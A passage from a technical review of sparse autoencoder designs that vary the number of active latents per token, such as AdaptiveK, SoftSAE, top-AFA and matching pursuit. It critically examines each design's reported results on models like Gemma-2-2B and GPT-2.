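4. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE encodes the remainder, which gives $z_{n,t}$, the novel part.

The "predictable" part of an activation is closer to the best description of that activation in terms of earlier tokens than to a forecast made before seeing it. This is because the method uses the current activation to set how much weight each earlier token gets.

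The training loss is the squared error of the full reconstruction plus a sparsity term that applies only to $z_{n,t}$, so the predictable part can use many latents without adding to the sparsity term. Its effective rank, the number of independent patterns it uses over a passage, is only 20 to 30, but Lubana and colleagues put its average number of non-zero entries about two orders of magnitude higher. That is about 2,000 latents, close to the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B activation. Lubana and colleagues argue that low rank is an alternative kind of sparsity, which is a reasonable way to describe a whole passage but less helpful for reading off which latents describe one token.

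They trained the method and several standard SAEs on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them on three kinds of text:

| Measure | Text | TopK | BatchTopK | Predictable part trained alone | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized error | Stories | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.139 |
| Normalized error | Web text | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.36 | 0.139 |
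| Normalized error | Code | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.38 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | Stories | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained | Web text | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Variance explained | Code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The normalized error and FVE do not add up to one, so they must use different baselines. On either measure, Temporal Feature Analysis is slightly ahead of BatchTopK on stories, level with it on web text and no better on code. A tie is a weak result, because Temporal Feature Analysis has some 2,000 extra latents outside its sparsity budget. In the fully trained model, these latents produce the predictable part, which accounts for about three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. The novel part explains 64% to 66%.

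The method does better at showing how a text is organised. Lubana and colleagues split the activations along each story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy. They then scored how closely the similarities between tokens in each set of latent values matched those in each part. The match with the slow part was 0.75 for the predictable latents and 0.35 for both TopK and BatchTopK. Tokens from the same event in a story also had similar predictable latents, whereas standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

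In another test, a prompt listed words in the order of a random walk on a small grid, and only the predictable part reproduced the grid's layout. Replacing that part with the values for a different grid position changed the language model's predictions as expected for four of the nine positions. BatchTopK can vary the number of active latents per token but behaved much like TopK in these tests, so that number does not seem to be the main obstacle to recovering this kind of structure.

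Temporal Feature Analysis also keeps the assumption about sparsity, but applies it to the novel part, which it treats as independent and identically distributed over positions. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong too. If the predictable part absorbed everything that accumulates over a text, the novel part might need about the same number of latents at every position, but they do not test this.

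Their training results hint that the amount of new information may differ between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the novel part used TopK, it often took over the whole reconstruction and left the predictable part useless. Switching the novel part to BatchTopK made training stable, but they do not investigate why. The method also worked less well late in the model. At layer 26, about 81% of the way through, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that standard SAEs may suit late layers better than middle ones.

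### Comparing counts with local dimension

Bussmann and colleagues, Ayonrinde, and Lubana and colleagues do not compare a token's number of active latents with the local dimension around it. Both are known only for the beginning-of-sequence token. Its count is low, as expected, but in Ayonrinde's SAE it is still about ten times higher than necessary. Hindupur and colleagues come closer to such a comparison with synthetic clusters, where the number of active latents did rise with dimension, but real activations are unlikely to be so regular.

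A test could compare the number of active latents in a BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE with the local dimension estimated for each activation, as in *Less is More*. A correlation between the two would not be enough, because activations with larger norms push more scores over the threshold. The test should therefore compare tokens whose activations have similar norms. It should also exclude the beginning-of-sequence token, which could create a correlation by itself if it appeared often in the sample. The same test would apply to SAEs that predict the number of latents from the input, since the predictor can learn to track the strength of features instead of their number.

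## Predicting the number of latents from the input

In BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the number of active latents depends on how many latent scores pass a cutoff. Two more recent designs first compute $k$ from the activation and then apply the ordinary TopK rule with that $k$. AdaptiveK, which Yao and colleagues published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, bases $k$ on an estimate of the text's complexity. SoftSAE, which Stępień and colleagues released in May 2026, trains a small network to choose $k$ by its effect on the reconstruction error. As of October 2026, SoftSAE appears to be the latest SAE of this kind.

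### How AdaptiveK chooses k

AdaptiveK needs examples of simple and complex text, so Yao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to label 260,000 passages from the Pile, each 1,024 tokens long. They asked it to rate six aspects of each passage from 0 to 10 and combine the ratings into one score. Conceptual density counts for 25% of the score, vocabulary and syntax for 20% each, specialist knowledge for 15%, and logical structure and reliance on outside context for 10% each. The instructions for rating syntax mention sentence length, nested clauses and the share of sentences in the passive voice.

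Next, they took the language model's activation at the last token of each passage and fitted a linear probe, which predicts the score as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, $c = w^\top x + b$. They used ridge regression, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - (w^\top x_i + b)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the score GPT-4.1-mini gave to passage $i$ and the second term discourages large weights. They fitted the probe on 250,000 passages and kept 10,000 for testing. On Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.72 (Pearson), so the probe accounts for about half of the variance in the scores. Its typical error was 1.41 points. A small neural network reached 0.74 and an ensemble of decision trees 0.71, so a straight-line fit loses little. Predictions were better on larger models. In Gemma-2-2B,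 the correlation rose from 0.77 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 22.

A sigmoid curve then turns the score into $k$:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c/10 - 0.5)}},$$

with $k_{\min} = 20$, $k_{\max} = 320$ and a steepness $s$ of 6. Since the curve flattens towards its limits without reaching them, a score of 0 gives 34 latents and a score of 10 gives 306. These are also the lowest and highest values in the plots for Gemma-2-2B. A score of 5 gives 170. Yao and colleagues describe the midpoint as corresponding to a "base" $k$ of 80, but their own examples follow the formula:

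| Passage | Score from GPT-4.1-mini | Score from the probe | $k$ | Active latents | $k$ if the probe were exact (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of French job titles | 1.2 | 3.18 | 95 | 95 | 48 |
| Log of a web request | 3.5 | 4.26 | 137 | 137 | 107 |
| Discussion questions about a novel | 5.2 | 5.39 | 187 | 187 | 179 |
| Program code with comments | 6.2 | 6.05 | 216 | 216 | 222 |
| Physics abstract | 9.1 | 9.19 | 298 | 242 | 296 |
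| Mathematics paper | 9.6 | 8.91 | 294 | 294 | 302 |

The physics abstract has fewer active latents than its $k$ allows, presumably because only 242 latents had positive scores.

The paper's text gives the range of active latents as 103 to 394, but the maximum possible is 320. In the matching chart, which covers six passages run through Pythia-160M, the counts range from 91 to 294. The 394 is therefore almost certainly a misprint for 294, and 103 is only one of the two counts for the simplest passages.

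The job titles received twice as many latents as their label called for, and this seems to be typical of simple passages. On Gemma-2-2B, AdaptiveK should give passages labelled 0 to 2 between 34 and 63 latents, but it gave them 112 on average. Passages labelled 8 to 10 received 275 on average, close to what the formula prescribes. A regression with a correlation well below 1 pulls its predictions towards the average. Most passages in the sample have fairly high labels, so the predictions are pulled furthest for simple passages, where AdaptiveK was meant to save the most latents.

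Yao and colleagues plot $k$ against the labels and find a roughly linear relationship, which they treat as evidence that complex texts need more latents. But the formula assigns a larger $k$ to every higher score, so the plot would slope upwards as long as the probe worked, even if complex texts didn't need more latents. To test the claim, one could train an SAE with a fixed $k$ and check whether its error grows with the complexity score, or count how many latents each passage needs to reach the same error.

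### Training on one token per passage

Training has three phases:

1. Fit the probe to the labels.
2. Freeze the probe and train the SAE with the $k$ that the probe gives for each activation. The loss is the squared error plus the auxiliary loss for dead latents and a small L1 penalty, divided by the activation's length.
3. For the last 10% of training, update the probe and the SAE together. The loss now also includes the probe's prediction error and a penalty for moving the probe away from its fitted weights.

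The third phase is supposed to let the two parts adapt to each other while the last penalty keeps the reconstruction error from corrupting the probe. But it's hard to see how the reconstruction error could affect the probe. The selection rule is a hard TopK with a whole number of latents, so a tiny change to the probe's weights usually leaves $k$ the same and produces no gradient. Yao and colleagues don't describe a soft version of this step or a substitute gradient for it.

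The whole run also lasts only about 122 updates, because the SAE trains on the same 250,000 last-token activations as the probe, in batches of 2,048. The third phase lasts about 12 updates. Bussmann and colleagues trained their BatchTopK SAEs on a billion tokens. Yao and colleagues attribute the small dataset to the cost of labelling, but labelling limits only the probe, and they note that one could label a subset of the passages and train the SAE on all of them. The language model has to process each passage in full anyway, which produces about 256 million activations, and the SAE trains on only one in 1,024 of them.

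This makes the baselines hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues trained seven other kinds of SAE, including TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU, on the same 250,000 activations, and report that AdaptiveK had a lower error than all of them at the same sparsity across eight language models. After 122 updates, though, the design that learns fastest may have the lowest error, and the ranking could be different after a billion tokens. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, AdaptiveK had an FVE of 0.743 with an average $k$ of 214. In the experiments of Stępień and colleagues on the same layer, TopK reached 0.904 with 160 active latents. The two experiments used different text and perhaps different formulas for FVE, but such a large gap suggests that the SAEs in the AdaptiveK comparison were far from fully trained.

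*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE can perform well without having reproducible latents, meaning latents that can be matched one to one across runs. So even if AdaptiveK reconstructs activations well for the amount of data it saw, its dictionary may depend heavily on the particular run.

Yao and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from SAEBench's absorption test, which they see as a sign that AdaptiveK needs less data. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, its mean absorption fraction was 0.014, lower than those of SAEBench's own SAEs, which were trained on 2,000 times as many tokens. But absorption happens when a specific latent fires in place of a general one, and an SAE that has had only 122 updates may not have learned many specific latents yet. When all SAEs had the same small amount of training data, AdaptiveK did well but was not always first.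 SAEs with Matryoshka training, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, were slightly better at concentrating a concept in one or a few latents.

### How much the varying count contributes

The appendix contains an experiment that bears directly on whether varying $k$ helps, though Yao and colleagues present it as a check on the choice of steepness. A flatter curve gives all passages similar values of $k$, and a steeper one spreads them out. They also tried larger values of $k_{\max}$. All of these runs used Gemma-2-2B:

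| Setting | Range of $k$ on test passages | Average $k$ | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 2$ | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| $s = 4$ | 118–267 | 203 | 0.741 |
| $s = 6$ | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| $s = 8$ | 80–304 | 222 | 0.743 |
| $s = 12$ | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |
| $s = 6$, $k_{\max} = 480$ | 132–435 | 313 | 0.768 |
| $s = 6$, $k_{\max} = 640$ | 170–579 | 415 | 0.789 |

Increasing the steepness from 2 to 6 widens the range from 82 to 195 latents, raises the average $k$ by 26, and raises FVE by 0.005. In the rows with a larger $k_{\max}$, 99 extra latents added 0.025 to FVE, and at that rate 26 would add about 0.007 by themselves. Increasing the steepness to 12 widens the range again and adds another 18 latents on average, but FVE falls slightly. So varying $k$ with complexity seems to improve reconstruction very little, if at all. If that's right, AdaptiveK's lead over TopK in the other comparisons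 must come from something else, perhaps the extra loss terms.

The same rows show that the method still requires a choice of sparsity. Yao and colleagues argue that one AdaptiveK run replaces six TopK runs at different values of $k$, and they report a training time on Gemma-2-2B of 11,084 minutes, against 13,955 for a single TopK SAE. These times exclude labelling. More importantly, each run gives only one average number of active latents, about 215 on every model they tried, which is determined by their passages' scores and the chosen curve. A researcher who wanted an average of 40 would have to change the limits and train again.

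### One label for a thousand tokens

AdaptiveK labels whole passages, although the argument for varying $k$ is about tokens. A full stop and a technical term in the same physics paper have the same label. The probe is fitted to predict each passage's score from the activation at its last token. Anything specific to that token is noise for this prediction, so ridge regression gives weight to directions that stay the same across the passage. If the probe succeeds completely, the full stop and the technical term get the same $k$, and AdaptiveK has the same problem within a single text that TopK has across all texts.

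Yao and colleagues address tokens in an appendix. They argue that because their passages end at arbitrary points, often in the middle of a sentence, the probe should work at any position. They evaluated a Gemma-2-9B SAE at six positions:

| Position in the text | 10 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 267 | 282 | 285 | 285 | 286 | 290 |
| FVE | 0.787 | 0.826 | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.815 |

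This shows that the SAE still reconstructs activations about equally well away from the end of a passage, even though it was trained only on last tokens. It doesn't show that $k$ suits each individual token, because an average over a position mixes full stops with technical terms, and Yao and colleagues don't report how $k$ varies among the tokens of one text.

The small increase with position is consistent with Lubana and colleagues' finding that the dimension of activations grows through a text. But most of the increase comes before token 100, and a probe for complexity could produce it by becoming more confident as it sees more of a difficult passage. The table's values are also odd. It gives Gemma-2-9B a $k$ of 290 at position 1000, but the average over all test passages was 215 at the last token, only a couple of dozen tokens later. Presumably the passages behind the table were few or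 unusually complex.

The labels also differ from local dimension in a deeper way, because GPT-4.1-mini rates how hard a passage would be for a human reader. Rare words raise the score, but a rare word may need only one latent if the dictionary has one for it. Conversely, a plain sentence in the middle of a novel may require the language model to track several characters, a place and a tone, all of which take up directions in the activation. The ratings may well correlate with the number of directions, but Yao and colleagues do not test this.

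### How SoftSAE learns k

SoftSAE needs no labels. It passes the activation $x$ through a small network with one hidden layer, the Dynamic Sparsity MLP, and computes

$$\hat{k} = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x)) \cdot k_{\max},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. The hidden layer is as wide as the dictionary, and its weights start as a copy of the encoder's. For Gemma-2-2B that means about 38 million extra weights, half as many again as the encoder and decoder have together. Stępień and colleagues set $k_{\max}$ to twice the target average. With a target of 40, no token can have more than 80 active latents, however many it needs.

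To train this network, the loss has to respond to small changes in $\hat{k}$, which it does not do under hard TopK. SoftSAE therefore uses a soft version of the rule from *LapSum* (2025), a method for making sorting and selection differentiable. Each latent gets a weight between 0 and 1 instead of being kept or dropped. For scores $z_i$ and a temperature $\alpha$, the weights are

$$p_i = F\!\left(\frac{z_i - b}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sum_i p_i = \hat{k},$$

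where $F$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 (it is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution). The operator chooses the cutoff $b$ so that the weights add up to exactly $\hat{k}$, which doesn't have to be a whole number. The decoder then uses $p_i z_i$ in place of $z_i$.

For example, suppose a token's scores are 4.1, 3.0, 2.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and $\hat{k} = 2.5$. At a low temperature the weights are almost exactly 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The third latent contributes 1.1, half its value. If the latents' directions are at right angles and the scores are accurate, that latent's share of the squared error is 1.1², or 1.21. Raising $\hat{k}$ to 2.6 increases the latent's weight to 0.6 and reduces the error to 0.77. Because the error has a slope with respect to $\hat{k}$, backpropagation can use it to train the network that produced $\hat{k}$.

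Left to itself, this slope would push $\hat{k}$ up to its maximum on every token, since another latent nearly always reduces the error a little. A second term in the loss charges for exceeding the target $k$ on average:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right).$$

This is a smoothed version of a penalty that stays at zero up to the target and then grows by 1 for each extra latent. With $\beta = 5$, the value Stępień and colleagues use in their experiments, the penalty is about 0.001 when the average is one latent below the target, 0.14 at the target, and 1.0 when it is one latent above. They smooth the corner because the average is near the target for most of training, and a slope that jumps between 0 and 1 made training unstable. They also found that without the small penalty below the target, SAEs tended to use too many latents after training.

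With soft weights, a latent with a tiny weight still contributes something, so the SAE can store information in latents that add almost nothing to the count of active latents. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues end training with a period of hard selection. They freeze the network that predicts $\hat{k}$, round $\hat{k}$ to a whole number, and train the rest of the SAE with ordinary TopK. This period covers the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps on Gemma-2-2B and the last 6,000 of 40,000 on CLIP. After training, the SAE always uses hard selection.

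### SoftSAE on Gemma-2-2B

Stępień and colleagues compared SoftSAE with TopK, BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka SAE requires the smaller dictionaries inside the full one to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which discourages specific latents from taking over the work of general ones. Results for two of the five targets were:

| Target $k$ | SAE | L0 | FVE | Absorption | Splitting | Targeted probe perturbation |
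|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | TopK | 40.0 | 0.857 | 0.275 | 2.15 | 0.022 |
| 40 | BatchTopK | 38.3 | 0.857 | 0.267 | 1.81 | 0.023 |
| 40 | Matryoshka | 37.2 | 0.845 | 0.056 | 1.04 | 0.044 |
| 40 | SoftSAE | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.226 | 1.35 | 0.023 |
| 320 | TopK | 320.0 | 0.927 | 0.048 | 1.12 | 0.174 |
| 320 | BatchTopK | 302.3 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 1.31 | 0.062 |
| 320 | Matryoshka | 297.3 | 0.914 | 0.110 | 1.23 | 0.178 |
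| 320 | SoftSAE | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.029 | 1.31 | 0.250 |

SoftSAE reconstructs activations less accurately than TopK, even though TopK uses the same number of latents for every token. At a target L0 of 40, some of the gap arises because SoftSAE's actual L0 was only 36.7. Interpolating between TopK's results gives an FVE of about 0.852 at that L0, which reduces the gap from 0.011 to 0.006. BatchTopK's FVE was also higher than SoftSAE's, by 0.008 at a target of 320, where their L0 was practically the same, and by 0.013 at 160, where BatchTopK used two fewer latents.

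On CLIP image embeddings, SoftSAE's FVE is 0.001 to 0.004 below TopK's at every target from 60 to 220 after the same interpolation. Before interpolation the two look level (0.906 against 0.904 at a target of 100, for instance), but SoftSAE used more latents than its target there. Stępień and colleagues write that SoftSAE slightly outperforms BatchTopK on these embeddings, but their table does not support this.

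So a network that chooses $k$ for each input did worse on reconstruction than ranking scores across a batch, and usually worse than using the same $k$ everywhere. Predicted counts could still be useful, because the soft training phase or the abrupt change to hard selection may have damaged the dictionary. One way to test them would be to keep SoftSAE's trained dictionary and shuffle the predicted values of $\hat{k}$ between tokens. If reconstruction barely got worse, the predictions would contain little useful information about how many latents each token needs.

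The case for SoftSAE depends more on the quality of its latents. It had less absorption than TopK at every target except 20, and at 320 it had the least absorption of all four SAEs and the best score on targeted probe perturbation. But at 40, the Matryoshka SAE had about a quarter of SoftSAE's absorption, with almost the same FVE. The Matryoshka SAE also lets the number of active latents vary, through BatchTopK, but BatchTopK without nested dictionaries had nearly as much absorption as TopK. The reduction in absorption at 40 therefore came mostly from the nested training.

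Some of the differences at high $k$ may be noise. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rose from 0.004 at $k = 160$ to 0.110 at 320, and SoftSAE's targeted probe perturbation score was the lowest of the four at 80 but the highest at 320. Stępień and colleagues also report that SoftSAE beats TopK and BatchTopK at spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when it should detect their profession. SoftSAE did beat both at four of the five targets, but at 80 it scored 0.100, against 0.101 for TopK and 0.111 for BatchTopK.

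Training SoftSAE took about 6 hours on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, and about 2 hours instead of 1.5 on CLIP. Most of the extra time goes into the soft selection step, which Stępień and colleagues say becomes a bottleneck for large dictionaries, such as those with 65,536 latents. *Fast LapSum* (2026) offers a faster version of the same operator for inputs with around a million entries. Building it into an SAE could remove the bottleneck.

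### Whether predicted k follows local dimension

Stępień and colleagues claim that SoftSAE aligns the number of active latents with the local dimension of the data, but they never measure local dimension. They cite LIDL, a 2022 estimator that two of them helped develop, for the idea that local dimension varies, but they do not run it on the activations that their SAEs encode.

The evidence that $\hat{k}$ tracks complexity comes from examples. In ImageNet, a standard photo collection, the images with the lowest $\hat{k}$ mostly contain one object, often a bird, on a plain background. Those with the highest $\hat{k}$ mostly contain writing or several objects. For text, $\hat{k}$ is higher for sentences that take more context and knowledge to understand. These examples come mostly from the two ends of the range, so they don't show how well $\hat{k}$ tracks complexity for most of the data.

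In the masking test, Stępień and colleagues removed or degraded parts of images with a high $\hat{k}$ and computed $\hat{k}$ again. Covering parts with black rectangles consistently lowered it. Gradual blurring, filling in an object with its background, and cropping along existing borders lowered it more. Stępień and colleagues suggest that the network partly treats the sharp edges of an artificial rectangle as information. They show example images but don't report average effects.

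The test has a weakness that more images wouldn't fix. All the images started with an unusually high $\hat{k}$, and extreme values are partly due to chance. Almost any change would therefore be expected to move $\hat{k}$ towards the average, whether or not it made the image simpler. A fair test would also add objects to images with a low $\hat{k}$, or apply changes that leave the content alone, such as mirroring.

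The training objective gives another reason to doubt the claim. SoftSAE minimises the squared error subject to a limit on the average number of latents, which is the problem that BatchTopK solves. If the network could predict perfectly, it would raise $\hat{k}$ on each token until one more latent would reduce the error by the same amount on every token, as BatchTopK's single multiplier requires. In the earlier example of a token with many strong features and a token with a few weak ones, a perfect SoftSAE with the same budget would also give the second token no latents. Stępień and colleagues call BatchTopK's variation "largely incidental", but this criticism also applies to the ideal version of their own method.

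BatchTopK still differs from SoftSAE in that it keeps high-scoring latents even where they are redundant. SoftSAE's network learns from the actual change in error, so it can learn to assign a lower $\hat{k}$ where the next latent would only repeat what the active ones already represent. Its count should then be closer than BatchTopK's to the number of separate directions. Stępień and colleagues do not report how often this happens, or how much $\hat{k}$ differs from BatchTopK's count for the same tokens.

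The claim about dimension would be easiest to check on CLIP, because each image has exactly one embedding. The test proposed earlier for BatchTopK, which compares latent counts with local dimension among activations of similar length, would work on these embeddings with LIDL as the estimator. Running it on both designs would show whether latent counts correlate better with local dimension when the extra network sets them than when a threshold does.

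## Adding latents until the activation is accounted for

SoftSAE and AdaptiveK choose the number of latents before they reconstruct the activation. An SAE can instead add latents one at a time and stop when they account for enough of the activation. Another option is to train the SAE on an objective whose best solution gives each token as many latents as its local dimension.

### Matching the norm

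Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, developed a rule called top-AFA, for approximate feature activation. It rests on Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose an activation $x$, after subtracting the SAE's offset, is a sum of directions $d_i$ of length one with values $z_i$. Its squared norm (its squared length as a vector) is

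$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i z_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

If the directions are at right angles, the second sum is zero, and the squares of the latent values add up to the squared norm of the activation. The norm is available before encoding, so it can serve as a target:

1. Compute the norm of the activation.
2. Compute all latent scores, set negative ones to zero, and sort the rest from largest to smallest.
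3. Add up the squares of the sorted scores one latent at a time, and take the square root of each running total.
4. Keep the number of latents whose combined norm is closest to the target.

For an activation of squared norm 25, the target is 5. With latent values of 3, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, the rule keeps all five:

| Latents kept | Value added | Sum of squares | Combined norm | Distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
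| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 | 4.69 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 24.25 | 4.92 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 25.25 | 5.02 | 0.02 |

Because the rule picks the closest match, it could exclude a stronger fifth latent. If that latent had a value of 1.3, the combined norm would be 5.09, which is further from 5 than the 4.92 reached with four latents, so the rule would stop at four.

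The directions in a dictionary can't all be at right angles, since there are more of them than dimensions. Lee and colleagues assume that they nearly are, and justify this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about mapping many points into fewer dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 12,288 latents, the lemma guarantees that a dictionary exists in which no two directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.5. This bound is weak, and Lee and colleagues report that trained dictionaries often exceed it. Random directions give a better justification for the rule. If 40 features of equal strength point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the squared norm of their sum typically differs from the sum of their squares by only about 5%. The approximation gets worse if features that occur together also point in similar directions.

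Lee and colleagues also prove limits on the error. With $\varepsilon$ for the largest cosine similarity between two directions and $h$ for the number of latents,

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)}.$$

The upper limit doesn't apply to the dictionaries SAEs use, because they have more directions than dimensions. Some combination of the directions with nonzero weights then adds up to zero. Scaling up those weights leaves $x$ at zero, so no finite upper limit can exist. In the formula, $\varepsilon(h-1)$ is then at least 1, which makes the denominator zero or negative. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the norm of the latents stays close to the norm of the activation.

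A more practical problem is that, under the rule's own assumption, matching the norm means reconstructing the activation perfectly. If directions are at right angles and scores are accurate, whatever norm is missing from the latents is exactly the reconstruction error. The rule keeps adding latents until almost no error remains, however small their contributions. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, this took more than 2,000 latents per token:

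| Rule | L0 | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 32$ | 32 | 0.065 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 256 | 0.026 |
| TopK, $k = 1{,}024$ | 1,023 | 0.00017 |
| Top-AFA, loss weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| Top-AFA, loss weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| Top-AFA, loss weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |

The L0 at the default weight was similar on layers 7 and 8 (2,067 and 2,104). Both are very high for an SAE, since reconstruction is trivial once the number of active latents approaches the 768 entries in a GPT-2 activation. Lee and colleagues report that top-AFA beats TopK and BatchTopK on layers 6 and 8, but the errors they compare are all close to zero, and TopK reaches that level with half as many active latents.

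The loss weight in the table applies to an extra training term, $(\lVert z\rVert - \lVert x\rVert)^2$, which pushes the two norms together. Lee and colleagues present top-AFA as a way to avoid tuning $k$, but they found that it improved on TopK only with this term, and they can't explain why a weight of 1/32 works best. Lowering the weight to 1/128 reduced L0 to 315, but the error was twice that of TopK with 32 latents. The designer therefore still has to choose the loss weight, and the weights that give sparser activations work badly.

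Overlapping latents distort the count further. If two latents split a feature of strength 1 into values of 0.6 and 0.4, their squares add up to only 0.52, so the rule adds more latents even though these two already account for the whole feature.

### Subtracting each latent before choosing the next

Matching pursuit avoids the double counting by removing what each latent explains before it chooses another. Mallat and Zhang published the algorithm for signal processing in 1993. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, and the same group in its companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), use it as the encoder of an SAE. Starting from the remainder $r_0 = x$, again with the offset subtracted, each step does the following:

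1. Compare the remainder with every direction in the dictionary and pick the latent $j$ with the largest $d_j \cdot r_{t-1}$.
2. Set the latent's value to that product, $z_t = d_j \cdot r_{t-1}$.
3. Subtract its contribution: $r_t = r_{t-1} - z_t d_j$.

Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (5, 1), and the dictionary has directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). Their scores are 5, 4.6 and 1. Keeping the top two would select A and B, although B mostly repeats A. Matching pursuit selects A first, which leaves (0, 1). B's score is now 0.6 and C's is still 1, so matching pursuit selects C, and nothing remains. An ordinary TopK SAE can partly compensate for this overlap because it learns encoder weights separately from its directions, but it still computes all its scores at once. Matching pursuit needs more computation, since selecting 100 latents takes 100 passes over the dictionary.

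Each step lowers the squared norm of the remainder by exactly the square of the new latent's value. After $T$ steps,

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^2 + \lVert r_T\rVert^2.$$

Lee and colleagues could only approximate this identity, but here it holds for any dictionary of unit-length directions. In the earlier example, values of 3, 3, 2 and 1.5 would leave a squared remainder of 0.75, so a fifth value could be at most 0.87, not 1.

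The natural place to stop adding latents is when the remainder falls below a chosen size. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested this on synthetic data built from a tree of 20 feature directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each input contained one parent feature and, 36% of the time, one of its children as well. The encoder ran until the norm of the remainder was below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. The second condition prevents an endless loop when no latent can reduce the remainder any further.

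When the directions within a level of the tree were uncorrelated or only mildly correlated (0.3), matching pursuit recovered the right latents with the right values, without a target L0. Since the strengths vary independently, local dimension here is one for some inputs and two for others, and the number of active latents changed with it. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs trained to the correct average L0 of 1.36 merged parent features into the latents for their children. At a correlation of 0.9, matching pursuit also failed to recover the dictionary. The data had no noise, which makes a tolerance of 0.05 easy to choose.

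On real networks the group trained with a fixed number of steps, so it has not shown how an error tolerance would distribute latents across real tokens. It did vary the number of steps after training, on activations from the image model DINOv2. Error kept falling as matching pursuit took more steps than in training. A TopK SAE often got worse with a larger $k$, and a ReLU SAE levelled off because it had no more positive scores to use.

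The same happened in a small test on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. At an L0 of 100 in training, TopK's error fell until $k$ reached 100 and then rose sharply, while matching pursuit kept improving. With matching pursuit, a researcher can therefore train one SAE and decide later how many latents to read. But by the identity above, an extra step cannot increase the error for any dictionary, so the falling error is not evidence that the extra latents correspond to features. In the same test, the number of independent patterns in which latents fired together rose with the number of steps, peaked, and then declined, which the group interprets as growing redundancy.

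### What an error tolerance means for different tokens

A fixed tolerance allows every token the same absolute error. Suppose all features have strength 1 and are at right angles, and the encoder stops once the squared norm of the remainder is at most 2. A token with 50 features then needs 48 latents, one with 10 needs 8, and one with 2 needs none because its whole activation is within the tolerance. The count rises one for one with local dimension, but the tokens with the fewest features have the largest share of them left out.

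Setting the tolerance as a share of each activation's squared norm spreads the lost features more evenly across tokens. At a 10% tolerance, the token with 50 features keeps 45 and the one with 10 keeps 9.

An error tolerance can also pick up structure that a threshold misses. In an earlier example, an activation was spread evenly over 100 directions at about 1 each, and a threshold of 3 let almost nothing through. An encoder would need around 75 latents to bring the squared remainder down from 100 to 25 if all the values were equal, and somewhat fewer if they varied. It would treat noise spread over 100 directions the same way, because the rule depends only on how much is left, not on what it consists of. The group acknowledges that matching pursuit may be brittle under extreme noise.

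The count also depends on the dictionary. Suppose features A and C, at right angles, are present with strengths 1 and 0.9, and the dictionary has a latent for each and a third pointing halfway between them. Matching pursuit picks the halfway latent first, with a value of 1.34, which leaves a remainder with a norm of 0.07. With a tolerance of 0.1, it stops after one latent, although two features are present. If the strengths were 1 and 0.2, it would pick A and then C, for a count of two. The local dimension is two in both cases. Matching pursuit is greedy, meaning it takes the best latent at each step without checking whether a different combination would be better.

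### A variational autoencoder with a gate

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, let the training objective set the count. Their design, VAEase, adapts the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives each latent a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single value. The VAE draws the latent's value at random from that distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the draws. For an activation with $d$ entries, the loss, averaged over the draws, is

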